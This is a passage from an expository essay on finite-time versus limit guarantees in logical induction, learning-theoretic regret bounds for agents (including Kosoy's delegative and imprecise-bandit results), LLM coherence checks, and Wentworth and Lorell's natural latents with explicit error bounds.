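Garrabrant and colleagues proved a version in which the function only has to work for provable sentences. Their proof also uses the fact that a logical inductor's limiting price for an unprovable sentence is below 1. Without this property, the claim is false. For example, a market that prices every sentence at 1 until a refutation appears prices every theorem correctly from the first day, even though there is no computable bound on how long it takes to correct its prices for refutable sentences.

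Working in inductive logic, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) proved in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that no computable function assigns coherent probabilities to all the sentences of arithmetic, so no program can compute a logical inductor's limiting prices to arbitrary accuracy. They also show that a program can approach coherent probabilities in the limit, but they consider such probabilities as useless to finite beings as ones that can't be defined in arithmetic at all. They call Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead "too quick" as a criticism of limit theorems, since statisticians use such theorems all the time. But they object that statisticians also have rates of convergence, and here there are none.

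I think this is right about the limiting prices but too harsh on logical induction. The result about theorems that are hard to prove concerns the nth sentence's price on day n, which a program can compute. The impossibility argument only rules out a single computable function that gives the date for every sentence. Each sentence still has a date, and a program may be able to compute the dates for some restricted classes. For digits of π, the copying market's date is when a proof by calculation appears.

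### Finite substitutes for a limit

One way around the impossibility is to state the rate in terms of a quantity that can't be computed from the sentence. If φ has a proof of ℓ characters, the copying market is right about φ from day ℓ onwards. This doesn't contradict the argument above, because no program can compute a bound on ℓ from φ alone. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how far ahead of day ℓ a logical inductor gets. Their proof gives one reason to expect slow learning when proofs are long. The trader that profits from underpriced theorems has a limited budget. Until the proofs arrive, that budget is tied up and the trader can't exploit further mistakes.

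A rate would also have to specify the traders. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, shows that a polynomial-time logical inductor sampled only on certain very widely spaced days also resists exponential-time traders, provided the deductive process is sampled on the same days. "Day n" therefore has little meaning by itself, and a useful rate would relate computing time to the class of traders the market must resist.

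One could also count swings instead of days. For the specific algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed, their lemmas imply a computable cap on how often a price crosses a gap, although they don't state one. The firm gains less than $1 in total, and all the other traders together can cost it at most $2. Suppose the trader from the convergence proof is number k on the firm's list. With a budget of $2, which it never exhausts, it has a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻², so it can't gain more than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺² dollars. It makes at least 5 cents per crossing, less at most $1. From day k, when the firm starts using it, the price can therefore cross between 40 and 60 cents at most

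20 × (12 × 2ᵏ + 1) ≈ 240 × 2ᵏ times.

Before day k there are at most k crossings. A program can find k from φ, so the cap is computable, but it is extremely large. If the list runs from shorter programs to longer ones, a trader with a 300-bit program could easily have k near 2³⁰⁰, and k appears in the cap's exponent. The same buy-low, sell-high argument gives a far better bound when the price has no predictable drift, as in a fair game. By Doob's upcrossing inequality, such a price makes at most two upward crossings of this gap on average if it always stays between 0 and 1.

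Even a small bound on the number of price jumps wouldn't determine when they happen. In the copying market, the price of φ jumps at most once, but no algorithm can predict whether or when it will.

Terence Tao (2007), in *Soft analysis, hard analysis, and the finite convergence principle*, discusses a finite substitute for convergence, now usually called metastability. A sequence converges if, for every ε, there is a day N after which it never again moves by more than ε. The difficulty is that "never again" covers infinitely many days. Cutting the statement off at some day t makes it empty, because every sequence of prices then satisfies it with N = t. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) gives a similar example about bets that no finite check can settle. The sentence "some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but it is true if we consider only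 the numbers up to t, whatever t is.

Metastability avoids this by fixing the length of the steady stretch in advance. For every ε > 0 and every function g, there is a day N such that the sequence moves by at most ε between day N and day N + g(N). A sequence has this property exactly when it converges, but N can sometimes be bounded even when there is no computable rate of convergence.

The price of φ in the copying market jumps at most once, so it stays constant either from day 1 to day 1,000,001 or from day 1,000,001 to day 2,000,001. A steady stretch of a million days therefore begins by day 1,000,001, even though nobody can compute the date of the jump. Similarly, if a price makes at most K swings, at least one of any K + 1 consecutive stretches has no swings. The cap above therefore gives a computable, though enormous, bound on when a steady stretch begins for a logical inductor.

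However, the price can be steady and wrong. If the shortest proof of φ has ten million characters, the copying market prices φ at 0 throughout both stretches. Metastability would help someone who needs probabilities to stay steady long enough to act on them, but it doesn't ensure that those probabilities are close to their final values.

*A systematic way of analysing proofs in probability theory* (2026) develops general results on extracting computable bounds of this kind from proofs about probability, so they needn't be worked out separately for each theorem. Some of these bounds don't depend on the underlying probability distribution.

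### The case for limit theorems

The limit theorems give no computable bound on how long each sentence's price takes to get close to its limit. Their best defense is that such a bound would require giving up computable prices, correct limits, or a language rich enough for arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues kept these three properties and gave up the bound. Regret bounds in learning theory do provide finite-time guarantees, but they apply to restricted classes of environments.

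Limit theorems can also show that no program can achieve a goal even with unlimited time, in which case there is no point in looking for a fast one. For example, a 2013 result by Will Sawin and Demski shows that no computable method can at once satisfy even a weak form of coherence, avoid certainty about unproved claims, and become certain of every general law as it sees all the instances. Garrabrant and colleagues cite this result and therefore did not aim for the last of these properties.

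Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed their algorithm for only two, computability and resistance to efficient exploitation, and ten more followed. The proofs don't depend on the details of the machine or the order in which traders are listed, whereas any convergence rate probably would.

I find the appeal to history in "Logical Induction" less convincing. The paper compares logical induction to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an uncomputable ideal that weighs every computable hypothesis, and notes that many methods in practical statistics combine predictors in a similar way. But this resemblance doesn't show that the ideal led to the methods. Boosting, one of the most successful, came out of computational learning theory, where finite bounds are the norm.

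The theory is still useful as a model. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, considers agents that cooperate if they can prove a suitable statement about their opponent. Such an agent either finds a proof within its budget or doesn't. While the agent is searching, a logical inductor would give it a degree of confidence that the opponent will cooperate.

Researchers who want to build on these conclusions can't use an exact theorem about coherent probabilities at any finite time, because Mercier and colleagues showed that no computable prices are coherent over all of arithmetic. A theorem with an error term could apply, and it might not need a convergence rate. Researchers can't tell from a price how close it is to its limit, but they can easily check whether the price of "φ or ψ" equals the sum of the prices of φ and ψ, at least when φ and ψ are known to contradict each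 other. If the two differ by 0.02 today, then today's ε is 0.02. The limit theorem guarantees that, for any finite list of such relations, the error eventually falls below any given positive bound and stays below it.

### Bounded and practical versions

Garrabrant and colleagues suggested testing a scaled-down logical inductor in a limited domain, with very fast traders and approximate prices found by standard optimization methods. Later work has mostly adopted parts of the idea.

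*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) describes an agent that, unlike a logical inductor, makes decisions. It faces a series of them and consults a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis recommends an option and predicts the reward, and it gains or loses influence according to how its predictions turn out. Only finitely many hypotheses are active at any time. If each takes on the order of g(t) steps at time t, the agent can run in about g(t) × q(t) steps, where q is any computable function that grows without bound, however slowly. The agent is therefore barely slower than the hypotheses it consults. This avoids the logical inductor's extremely long running time, but the guarantee is still a limit theorem, with no bound on how long the agent takes to start performing well.

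Work on language models keeps the trader from logical induction but drops the limit. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) introduced a method that generates questions logically related to the original, measures how much an arbitrageur could earn from the model's answers, and adjusts the probabilities to remove the profit. It uses a fixed list of checks. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applied a similar measure to stock market forecasts and found that incoherence was common and often sizable. Questions with richer logical relationships produced more incoherence, even for models that did well on simple ones. Such a finite measurement is an error term for coherence, but it covers only the relations tested, and no theorem guarantees that it will shrink.

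*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) tried to reduce incoherence through training. In one experiment, two copies of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters learned the same true and false facts. Training for one copy also included a penalty equal to the profit of the best trader in a small fixed class. If that copy gave a claim 70% and its negation 40%, for example, the penalty was half the excess over 100%, or 0.05. The project's results were mixed. For models of 3 billion parameters or more, logical bets within a single question format provided too little signal to train on. The best-supported positive finding was that penalizing incoherence on simpler bets largely stopped ordinary fine-tuning from making a model less coherent on more complex bets with the same vocabulary.

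## Learning theory: learnability in the limit and regret bounds

Logical induction covers every sentence of arithmetic but doesn't bound how long convergence takes. Learning theorists usually cover fewer environments but can often give such a bound. Kosoy's agenda defines learnability as a limit, but most of its theorems give convergence rates.

### Learnable in the limit

At each step, an agent acts, observes the result and collects a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each result, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. To handle an unlimited future, theorists multiply the reward at step n by γⁿ, where the discount γ is slightly below 1, and rescale the total to lie between 0 and 1. The horizon is then about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so with γ = 0.9999 most of the weight falls on roughly the next 10,000 steps.

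Regret, the shortfall compared with knowing the environment from the start, is measured on the same scale. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls a class of environments learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret goes to zero in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1. The agent does not know at the start which environment it is in, so the same family of policies has to work in all of them.

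Even a class of two environments can fail this test. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes such a class. In the first environment, action a pays 1 at every step, but taking action b even once ends all reward permanently. In the second, a and b swap roles. Any first action therefore ends all reward in one of the two environments. Choosing the first action at random gives a regret of about 1/2 in both, however long the horizon, and no policy does better in both. Kosoy uses the term "trap" for a state from which the agent cannot get back to good rewards.

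This holds for any algorithm, including one that does a lot of computation before it acts. People have avoided some traps, such as nuclear war, but they did so using knowledge that already ruled out one of the two environments.

In a discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have regret that vanishes in the limit, on average over some natural range of environments. Kosoy thinks that this is also true of deep reinforcement learning, but that nobody yet knows how to describe the range of environments or the rate of convergence.

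### A number for each horizon

A regret bound supplies the rate. It is simplest without discounting, where regret is a sum over N steps. Compare regret that grows as √N with regret that grows as N:

| Horizon N | Regret √N | Per step | Regret N | Per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

An agent with linear regret loses as much per step over a million steps as over ten thousand. If regret over N steps is at most √N, the average loss per step goes to zero, so the bound implies the limit statement. The limit statement does not imply the bound, because regret of N/ln(ln N) also vanishes per step but is still 0.38 per step at a million steps and 0.18 at 10¹⁰⁰.

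Real bounds have constants in front of the root. The standard test case is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of K slot-machine arms, each with a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. A well-known algorithm called UCB keeps an optimistic estimate for each arm and plays the arm with the highest one. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, quotes its guarantee for rewards between −1 and 1: regret is at most

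8√(K·N·ln N) + 3K.

With two arms, the bound is about 3,440 after 10,000 steps, or 0.34 per step, and about 0.042 per step after a million. The worst possible loss is 2 per step, so the bound is useful at both horizons. No algorithm can guarantee less than √(KN)/10, which is about 14 after 10,000 steps.

### One bound for a class, or one for each environment

The definition of learnability requires regret per step to go to zero in every environment, but the rate can differ between environments. Suppose there are infinitely many levers, numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., and one gives a reward of 1 per pull while the rest give nothing. If lever k is the good one, an agent that tries the levers in order and stays with the one that gives a reward has a regret of k − 1. For each k, the regret per step goes to zero as N grows, so the class is learnable.

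But if lever 2,000,000 is the good one, the agent earns nothing in its first million pulls. Any agent can try at most a million levers in a million pulls, so there are always levers it will almost certainly miss. No sublinear function of N bounds the regret for the whole class.

Some definitions rule this out. *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable* requires a single function R(T) that grows more slowly than T and bounds the regret for every member of the class after T rounds. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, require the worst regret in the class to grow no faster than Tᵖ for some p below 1. The levers are not learnable under either definition, so it matters which definition of learnability a theorem uses.

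In classification, a learner sees n labeled examples from an unknown distribution, and its learning curve shows how its error rate falls as n grows. The classical theory bounds only the worst error at each n over all distributions. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) drops this uniformity requirement and lets each distribution have its own constants. It proves that the learning curves for a given class of rules can then fall at only three rates: exponentially, in proportion to 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly.

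As an example of the exponential case, suppose the inputs are whole numbers and the correct label is "yes" for every number at or above an unknown threshold. The learner guesses that the threshold is the smallest "yes" input it has seen. Let p be the probability of drawing the smallest "yes" input that can occur. Once the learner has seen that input, it makes no more mistakes, so its expected error after n examples is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1 and n = 100, this is about 0.00003.

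The expected error falls exponentially for every distribution, but p can be arbitrarily small. If the only "yes" input has probability 0.01, the expected error after 100 examples is 0.01 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0037. For each n, some distribution gives an error of about 0.37/n, so the worst case falls only as 1/n. A universal rate therefore gives the shape of the curve, but a user who doesn't know p can't use it to calculate how many examples are needed to reach a given error.

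*Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* (2023) gives the condition for exponential rates when there are more than two labels, which is that the class has no infinite Littlestone tree. A Littlestone tree is a plan for an adversary who asks one question after another and can declare every answer wrong while staying consistent with some rule in the class. Without an infinite tree, some learner makes only finitely many mistakes against any adversary. The threshold class meets the condition because the first "yes", at input x, leaves only finitely many possible thresholds. Since x can be any number, there is no fixed cap on the number of mistakes.

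*When is inductive inference possible* shows that learners that predict step by step can succeed exactly when the hypothesis class is a countable union of classes that are each learnable online. Such classes have regret of about √T, with constants that may differ between hypotheses. For all other classes, regret can shrink arbitrarily slowly. The set of all computer programs, which is the setting of Solomonoff's theory of prediction, qualifies because it is countable.

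### AIXI and its prior

Marcus Hutter's AIXI (2000) extends Solomonoff's theory from prediction to action. It is an uncomputable agent that gives every computable environment a prior weight, higher for environments with shorter programs, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. The weights depend on the choice of programming language.

According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers had conjectured that AIXI would converge to optimal behavior in any computable environment. Orseau, and later Leike and Hutter in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), showed that it doesn't when the prior is badly chosen.

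Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, describes several such priors. For any number m, there is a programming language under which an AIXI with a horizon of m steps rates all behavior as equally good. The construction no longer works if the horizon is longer and the language stays the same. The limit therefore hides a constant, m, that can be arbitrarily large.

Another harmful prior puts nearly all its weight on environments where departing from some chosen policy ends all reward. AIXI then follows that policy as long as its expected reward stays above some positive threshold, so it never discovers that the prior was wrong. Thompson sampling is a partial remedy. The agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real.

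### Why bound both data and computation

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* starts from AIXI and lists what it lacks. AIXI does well on average over a large collection of possible universes, but people live in only one, and a good average guarantees little about performance in any particular universe. Kosoy also notes that evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running from lions, yet they can write code and design rockets. This suggests that intelligent agents have some performance guarantee that holds across many environments. For an AI that has to learn human values, the guarantee must also specify how fast it learns.

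The rate can't depend only on how much there is to learn. Suppose an agent must type a 20-bit password, one bit at a time, to reach a reward, and a wrong password sends it back to the start. An agent that knows the password can reach the reward in 20 steps, but one that has to learn those 20 bits needs about half a million attempts on average, or ten million steps.

Real agents have limited computing power, so the theory must also bound computation. Restricting AIXI to fast programs typically makes it computable but still far too slow. Polynomial-time algorithms approach the best possible performance for some simple hypothesis classes, but these classes exclude traps and are too limited to model the real world. If traps are allowed, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

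The two bounds are also needed together. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) explain why with an old device called Pitt's delaying trick. Suppose a problem has a 50-bit description and a learner needs 2⁵⁰ steps of computation to solve it. The learner can play at random for 2⁵⁰ rounds, about 10¹⁵, and do one step of the computation in each. Its running time is then polynomial in the number of rounds, and its regret is still sublinear in the limit because it wastes only finitely many rounds.

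A polynomial-time requirement is therefore vacuous if the regret guarantee holds only in the limit. Kosoy and Pathak require regret of at most T^(1−α) times a polynomial in the length of the description, for some fixed α above zero. A learner that wastes its first 2ᴸ rounds on a description of length L violates this bound once L is large enough.

### The agenda's theorems, 2019 to 2026

In the 2019 paper, Kosoy dealt with traps by adding an advisor. At each step, the agent either acts or lets the advisor act. The advisor never enters a trap, and it takes an optimal action with a probability above some ε. The agent starts with M hypotheses, samples one from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it for a while. It acts alone only if the action is safe under every hypothesis it still considers possible. On the scale from 0 to 1, its regret is at most

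C · [M⁶ · ln M · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions, t measures the cost of a recoverable mistake, and C is a constant that Kosoy doesn't specify. The number of delegations grows roughly as the fourth root of the horizon.

This improved on assuming that traps don't exist, but the bound is weak. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1, t = 1 and C = 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until the horizon passes 55 million steps.

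The theorem also assumes that one of the hypotheses is exactly true, which is unrealistic because the physical world is far more complex than any agent in it. In the 2024 thesis, Kosoy therefore used hypotheses that describe the world only partly. For each arm, a hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions, and an adversary may pick any of them in each round. Regret compares the learner's reward with the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. If the best arm guarantees an average of 0.7 and the adversary allows 0.8, a learner that plays this arm has negative regret.

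Kosoy proved that regret over N rounds is at most about

(R/S) · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N,

ignoring constants, logarithms and a term that doesn't grow as a power of N. D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and D_W is the number of independent equations that a hypothesis imposes on the expected outcome. R reflects how the hypotheses are scaled. S measures how squarely the solutions of these equations cut through the set of possible outcomes, and it falls to zero as they become tangent to it.

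The regret bound has to depend on S in some way. Kosoy constructs a family of problems, with a dimension D, in which regret is at least of order N^((D−3)/(D−1)) when S is around 1/N. For D = 21, this is N^0.9. As S goes to zero, the equations in this family turn into inequalities, so it matters a great deal that each hypothesis states an exact equation.

If the number of possible outcomes is finite, Kosoy gives a version of the regret bound with every constant written out. Even with three outcomes, D_Z = 2, a reward range of 2 and the other parameters set to 1, this bound doesn't improve on the trivial one until about 33 million rounds.

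Appel and Kosoy extended this framework from bandits to more general decisions, including episodic reinforcement learning. They define a quantity that measures how much regret an agent may have to accept when the possible models differ from its current beliefs by at most ε. A class is learnable in their uniform sense if this quantity shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the agent can estimate the environment well enough. It is not learnable if the quantity shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. Their upper and lower bounds on regret don't match. When the quantity shrinks as √ε, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as T^(1/2).

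For the 2024 bandits, the new regret bound has a factor of D_Z instead of D_Z². For reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and episodes of length H, the new bound is about H√(S³AT) after T episodes, whereas the earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). If we ignore constants and logarithms and put both bounds on the same reward scale, the new one is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A. With ten states and two actions, that is 20 million episodes.

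The agent estimates the environment with a prediction market, as in logical induction, but the market has only one bettor per hypothesis plus two extra. The total squared error of this small market's estimates has a finite bound that holds for any number of rounds. With 1,000 hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, the bound is about 12.2.

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studied a learner that predicts a set of labels instead of a single one, as when a program lists the symbols that could come next in a line of code. The prediction is correct if it contains the label that appears and no label that the true hypothesis forbids. Kosoy proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee in N rounds is either constant, of order √N, or N.

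A small example shows where √N comes from. The labels are 0 and 1, and both are possible on every input except one unknown input k, where the label is always 1. If the learner predicts {0, 1} on k, it makes a mistake, but it can't tell from the label 1. It can predict {0, 1} on each input until it has seen that input √N times with only 1s, and then switch to {1}. It then makes at most √N mistakes on k. On any other input, the switch causes at most one mistake, because a single 0 proves that the input isn't k. At most √N inputs can appear √N times, so the total is at most 2√N. For N = 10,000 rounds that is 200, and Kosoy's lower bound is 100.

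None of these theorems bounds computing time. Kosoy and Pathak bounded it in October 2026 for a special case of the 2024 bandits, in which the set of arms and the set of outcomes are each a ball. The learner doesn't know which combinations of arm and average outcome are possible, so it keeps an ellipsoid of combinations it considers possible.

1. If some arm has no possible outcome in the ellipsoid, play that arm. Otherwise, play the arm with the best guaranteed reward according to the ellipsoid.
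2. Play the arm n times and average the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid to include it.

Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there are only about log n of them, and each adds at most about n to the regret. In the other rounds, the average is off by about 1/√n, which adds about T/√n in total. Choosing n = T^(2/3) makes these two amounts about equal and gives regret of about T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million rounds. A better version ends a block as soon as the evidence against the ellipsoid is strong enough. Its regret is about √T, or 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak proved the first bound mostly themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, found the improvement.

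The result is hard to extend. If the outcomes form a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list, the problem becomes NP-hard. This is a natural case, and the one for which all the constants in the 2024 bound are known. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where learning is hard even though finding the best arm is easy once the true hypothesis is known.

The theorems compare as follows.

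| Result | What is finite | Constants | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative reinforcement learning (2019) | Hypotheses, states and actions | Explicit except for C | No bound |
| Imprecise bandits (2024) | Dimensions D_Z and D_W; arms can be infinite in number | All explicit if outcomes are finite, otherwise some are hidden | No bound |
| Robust decision making (2025) | Actions and observations for bandits; states, actions and episode length for reinforcement learning | Explicit in the general theorem, hidden in the final rates | No bound |
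| Ambiguous online learning (2025) | Labels | Exact minimum for each N in terms of trees; one unspecified factor in the general √N bound | No bound |
| Linear robust bandits (2026) | Dimensions of arms, outcomes and constraints | Polynomial in the dimensions, 1/S and the reward range | Polynomial in T and the problem's description |

"Asymptotic" therefore describes only part of learning theory. It fits the definition of learnability and the results on AIXI, but not the guarantee for UCB or the exact mistake counts. It partly fits a rate with hidden constants, because such a rate gives no numerical bound at any particular horizon.

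Learning theorists have also proved regret bounds with an error term. Appel and Kosoy describe bounds that include a term proportional to the number of rounds, T, with a coefficient that grows with the distance between the real environment and the nearest model. If the coefficient is 0.01, this term adds 10,000 to the regret over a million rounds. They object that such bounds typically need a model that is accurate in every state, whereas realistic models are accurate only in particular regions. They instead widen each hypothesis until it includes the real environment. The theorem then applies without an error term, but a wider hypothesis guarantees less reward, so the learner is held to a lower standard.

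## Theorems with error terms: natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell keep their conditions narrow and measure, in bits, how far the real environment is from meeting them, whereas Appel and Kosoy widen their hypotheses. Wentworth's research on natural abstraction asks why different minds arrive at similar concepts. Its two main theorems before 2023 had no error terms.

### The Telephone theorem and its critics

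The Telephone theorem is about a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before, as in the children's game. The information that the nth variable carries about the first falls to some limit as n grows. In that limit, the nth variable and the next one give the same probability distribution for the first.

The generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem applies to large systems in which each variable interacts with only a few others. If a small set of numbers contains all the information the variables provide about the system's unknown parameters, then most of the variables follow a distribution from the exponential family, a class that includes the bell curve.

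Wentworth used the Telephone theorem to argue that information travels far only through quantities that neighboring parts of a system share, such as the length of the whispered message. He hoped to use the other theorem to show that abstractions have a simple mathematical form. That proof failed, and he later estimated an 80% chance that the claim itself was false.

In 2023 Leon Lang, Erik Jenner and Lawrence Chan, who had written out full proofs of both theorems, objected that the results tend to concern infinite limits while abstraction happens in finite systems. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but in another galaxy noise has erased all trace of it. Similarly, if each person in a line flips a bit 1% of the time before passing it on, the tenth person still has about 0.56 bits of information about the original, but the Telephone theorem describes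 only the limit, where that information is zero.

Nate Soares of MIRI went further, writing that the theorem has content only in the infinite case and that this content isn't the limit of anything sensible about finite cases. For one version of the result, he had built an infinite example in which the mutual information in the limit differed from the limit of the mutual information in finite approximations. He wanted a theory that would explain concepts like "window", which would have to apply to finite cases because there are only finitely many windows.

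Wentworth agreed in his reply to Lang, Jenner and Chan that finite approximation was clearly the right way to go. He said he had left his proofs as sketches partly because he hadn't yet known how to handle it. He saw little point in making an argument rigorous in a framework he expected to replace. He also conceded that the finite case had turned out to be harder than he expected.

Wentworth and Lorell published the replacement in December 2023. They wrote that the new framework "handles approximation well, which was a major piece missing previously".

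### Mediation and redundancy

The standard example, which *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) also uses, is two batches of 1,000 rolls of the same biased die. To keep the numbers simple, suppose the die comes from a box with equal numbers of fair and loaded dice. The loaded dice land on six a quarter of the time instead of a sixth, and their other five faces are equally likely. Call the two batches X₁ and X₂, and let K be the kind of die.

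A variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ to within ε bits if

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε,

where the left side is the mutual information that the batches still share once Λ is known. The batches are independent given the kind of die, so K mediates with ε = 0.

A variable Λ is redundant to within δ bits if

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ δ and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ δ,

where H(Λ | X₁) is the average number of bits it takes to state Λ to someone who already knows X₁. A fair die gives about 167 sixes in 1,000 rolls and a loaded die about 250, with a typical deviation of 12 to 14, so either batch almost always identifies the die. By a standard inequality, the remaining uncertainty is at most

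(√(1/6 × 1/4) + √(5/6 × 3/4))¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005 bits.

A natural latent meets both conditions. K is therefore a natural latent with errors of 0 and 0.005 bits.

A variable can satisfy one condition perfectly and still fail the other. A constant is perfectly redundant, but it doesn't mediate at all, because the two batches share almost exactly 1 bit of information and a constant accounts for none of it. The complete record of the first batch mediates perfectly, but nobody could reconstruct it from the second batch.

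Wentworth and Lorell warn that a more precise summary can also do worse. Let Λ be the exact total number of sixes in both batches. Subtracting the number of sixes in the first batch from this total gives the number in the second. For a fair die and a typical total, the batches then have about 5 bits of mutual information, compared with none when only the kind of die is known.

In 2023 the redundancy condition was weaker: one batch had to reveal as much about Λ as both batches together. This allowed Λ to include irrelevant noise, such as the rainfall in Honolulu on some particular day, since neither batch reveals anything about that. The 2024 post assumed the stricter condition from the start, which made the proofs much shorter. (Whether every latent of the weaker kind can be turned into one of the stricter kind is a separate question.)

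### The central bound

Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ to within ε bits, and another variable Λ′ is redundant to within δ bits. Then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε + 2δ.

In other words, the mediator nearly determines anything that both observables reveal. Wentworth and Lorell compare the mediator to a pipe. If information can get from X₁ to X₂ only through the pipe, then whatever is present at both ends must have gone through it.

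The proof needs only the basic rules of entropy.

1. Split the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that would remain:
 H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁).
2. Extra knowledge never increases entropy on average, so the last term is at most H(Λ′ | X₁), which is at most δ.
3. X₁ shares at least as much information with the pair (Λ′, X₂) as with Λ′ alone:
 I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(Λ′, X₂; X₁ | Λ).
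4. Split the right side in two:
 I(Λ′, X₂; X₁ | Λ) = I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂).
5. The first of these terms is at most ε, by mediation. The second is at most H(Λ′ | Λ, X₂), because nobody can learn more about Λ′ than they don't already know. By redundancy, that is at most δ.

Adding the pieces gives δ + ε + δ.

Suppose the factory prints a label on each die and gets the kind wrong 1% of the time. Let Λ be the label and Λ′ the actual kind, K. Given the label, the batches share at most 0.081 bits of information, which is the entropy of a 1% chance of error. With ε = 0.081 and δ = 0.005, the bound is 0.091 bits. The true uncertainty about the die's kind, given its label, is 0.081 bits, so the bound is nearly tight. The example also rules out a smaller coefficient on ε, since more rolls would bring δ as close to zero as we like.

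Bits of uncertainty can be converted into a chance of error. The 2024 post defines "approximately determined" as low conditional entropy and leaves open whether this implies anything else. It does, because a standard inequality says that someone who makes the best guess is wrong with a probability of at most half the conditional entropy in bits. A bound of 0.091 bits therefore means that someone who guesses the kind of die from its label is wrong at most 4.6% of the time. (The real figure is 1%.)

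In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell prove the same bound, with the same constants, and apply it to a coin. Carol thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median result, in effect the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates between the two batches with zero error. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because someone who has seen only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median, almost all from coins that are close to fair. The bound is therefore 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

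They leave halving this figure as an exercise. The proof above already does so if we keep the two redundancy errors separate, because the first batch determines its own median with no error. The bound becomes 0 + 0 + 0.058 bits, while the actual uncertainty about the median, given the bias, is about 0.041 bits.

### Adding errors along a proof

The 2025 paper proves the bound with diagrams called Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables with arrows into it. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* takes a probability distribution as given and treats each diagram as a claim about it, whereas people usually draw a Bayes net to define a distribution. The claim's error is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the one the diagram describes.

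For example, the diagram X₁ ← Λ → X₂ represents mediation, and its error equals I(X₁; X₂ | Λ). The diagram Λ′ ← X₁ → Λ′ represents determinism. It requires two copies of Λ′ to be independent given X₁, which is possible only if X₁ leaves no uncertainty about Λ′. Its error equals H(Λ′ | X₁).

The paper's proof then goes as follows:

1. Start with X₁ ← Λ → X₂, which has an error of at most ε.
2. Attach a copy of Λ′ to X₁. This adds at most H(Λ′ | X₁), or δ.
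3. Attach another copy to X₂, which adds at most δ again. The diagram is now Λ′ ← X₁ ← Λ → X₂ → Λ′.
4. Drop X₁ and X₂, which can't increase the error. What remains is Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, whose error is H(Λ′ | Λ).

KL divergence suits this kind of bookkeeping because its chain rule splits a diagram's total error into one non-negative term for each variable. Suppose two diagrams hold approximately and some ordering of the variables respects the arrows in both. We can then build a third by taking each variable's incoming arrows from either one. Each term in the new diagram's error comes from one of the two originals, so its total error can't exceed the sum of theirs. The post calls this the Frankenstein rule. Another rule joins a model of a control system to a model of its environment through the sensors and actuators they share, and the error is again a sum of the parts' errors. If a proof uses only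 such rules, its approximate version follows almost automatically.

The extra bits that KL divergence counts are also a real cost to an agent that predicts with the simplified model.

The method's errors can add up when there are many variables. If each of 1,000 variables shares at most 0.001 bits with all the others, the rules guarantee only that they are jointly independent to within 1 bit. The bound in the general theorem of 2023 also grew with the number of variables. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the variables, for instance by treating 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500.

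The rules also need checking. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* originally included a rule about reordering variables that is false in general, although it held in the case the post needed.

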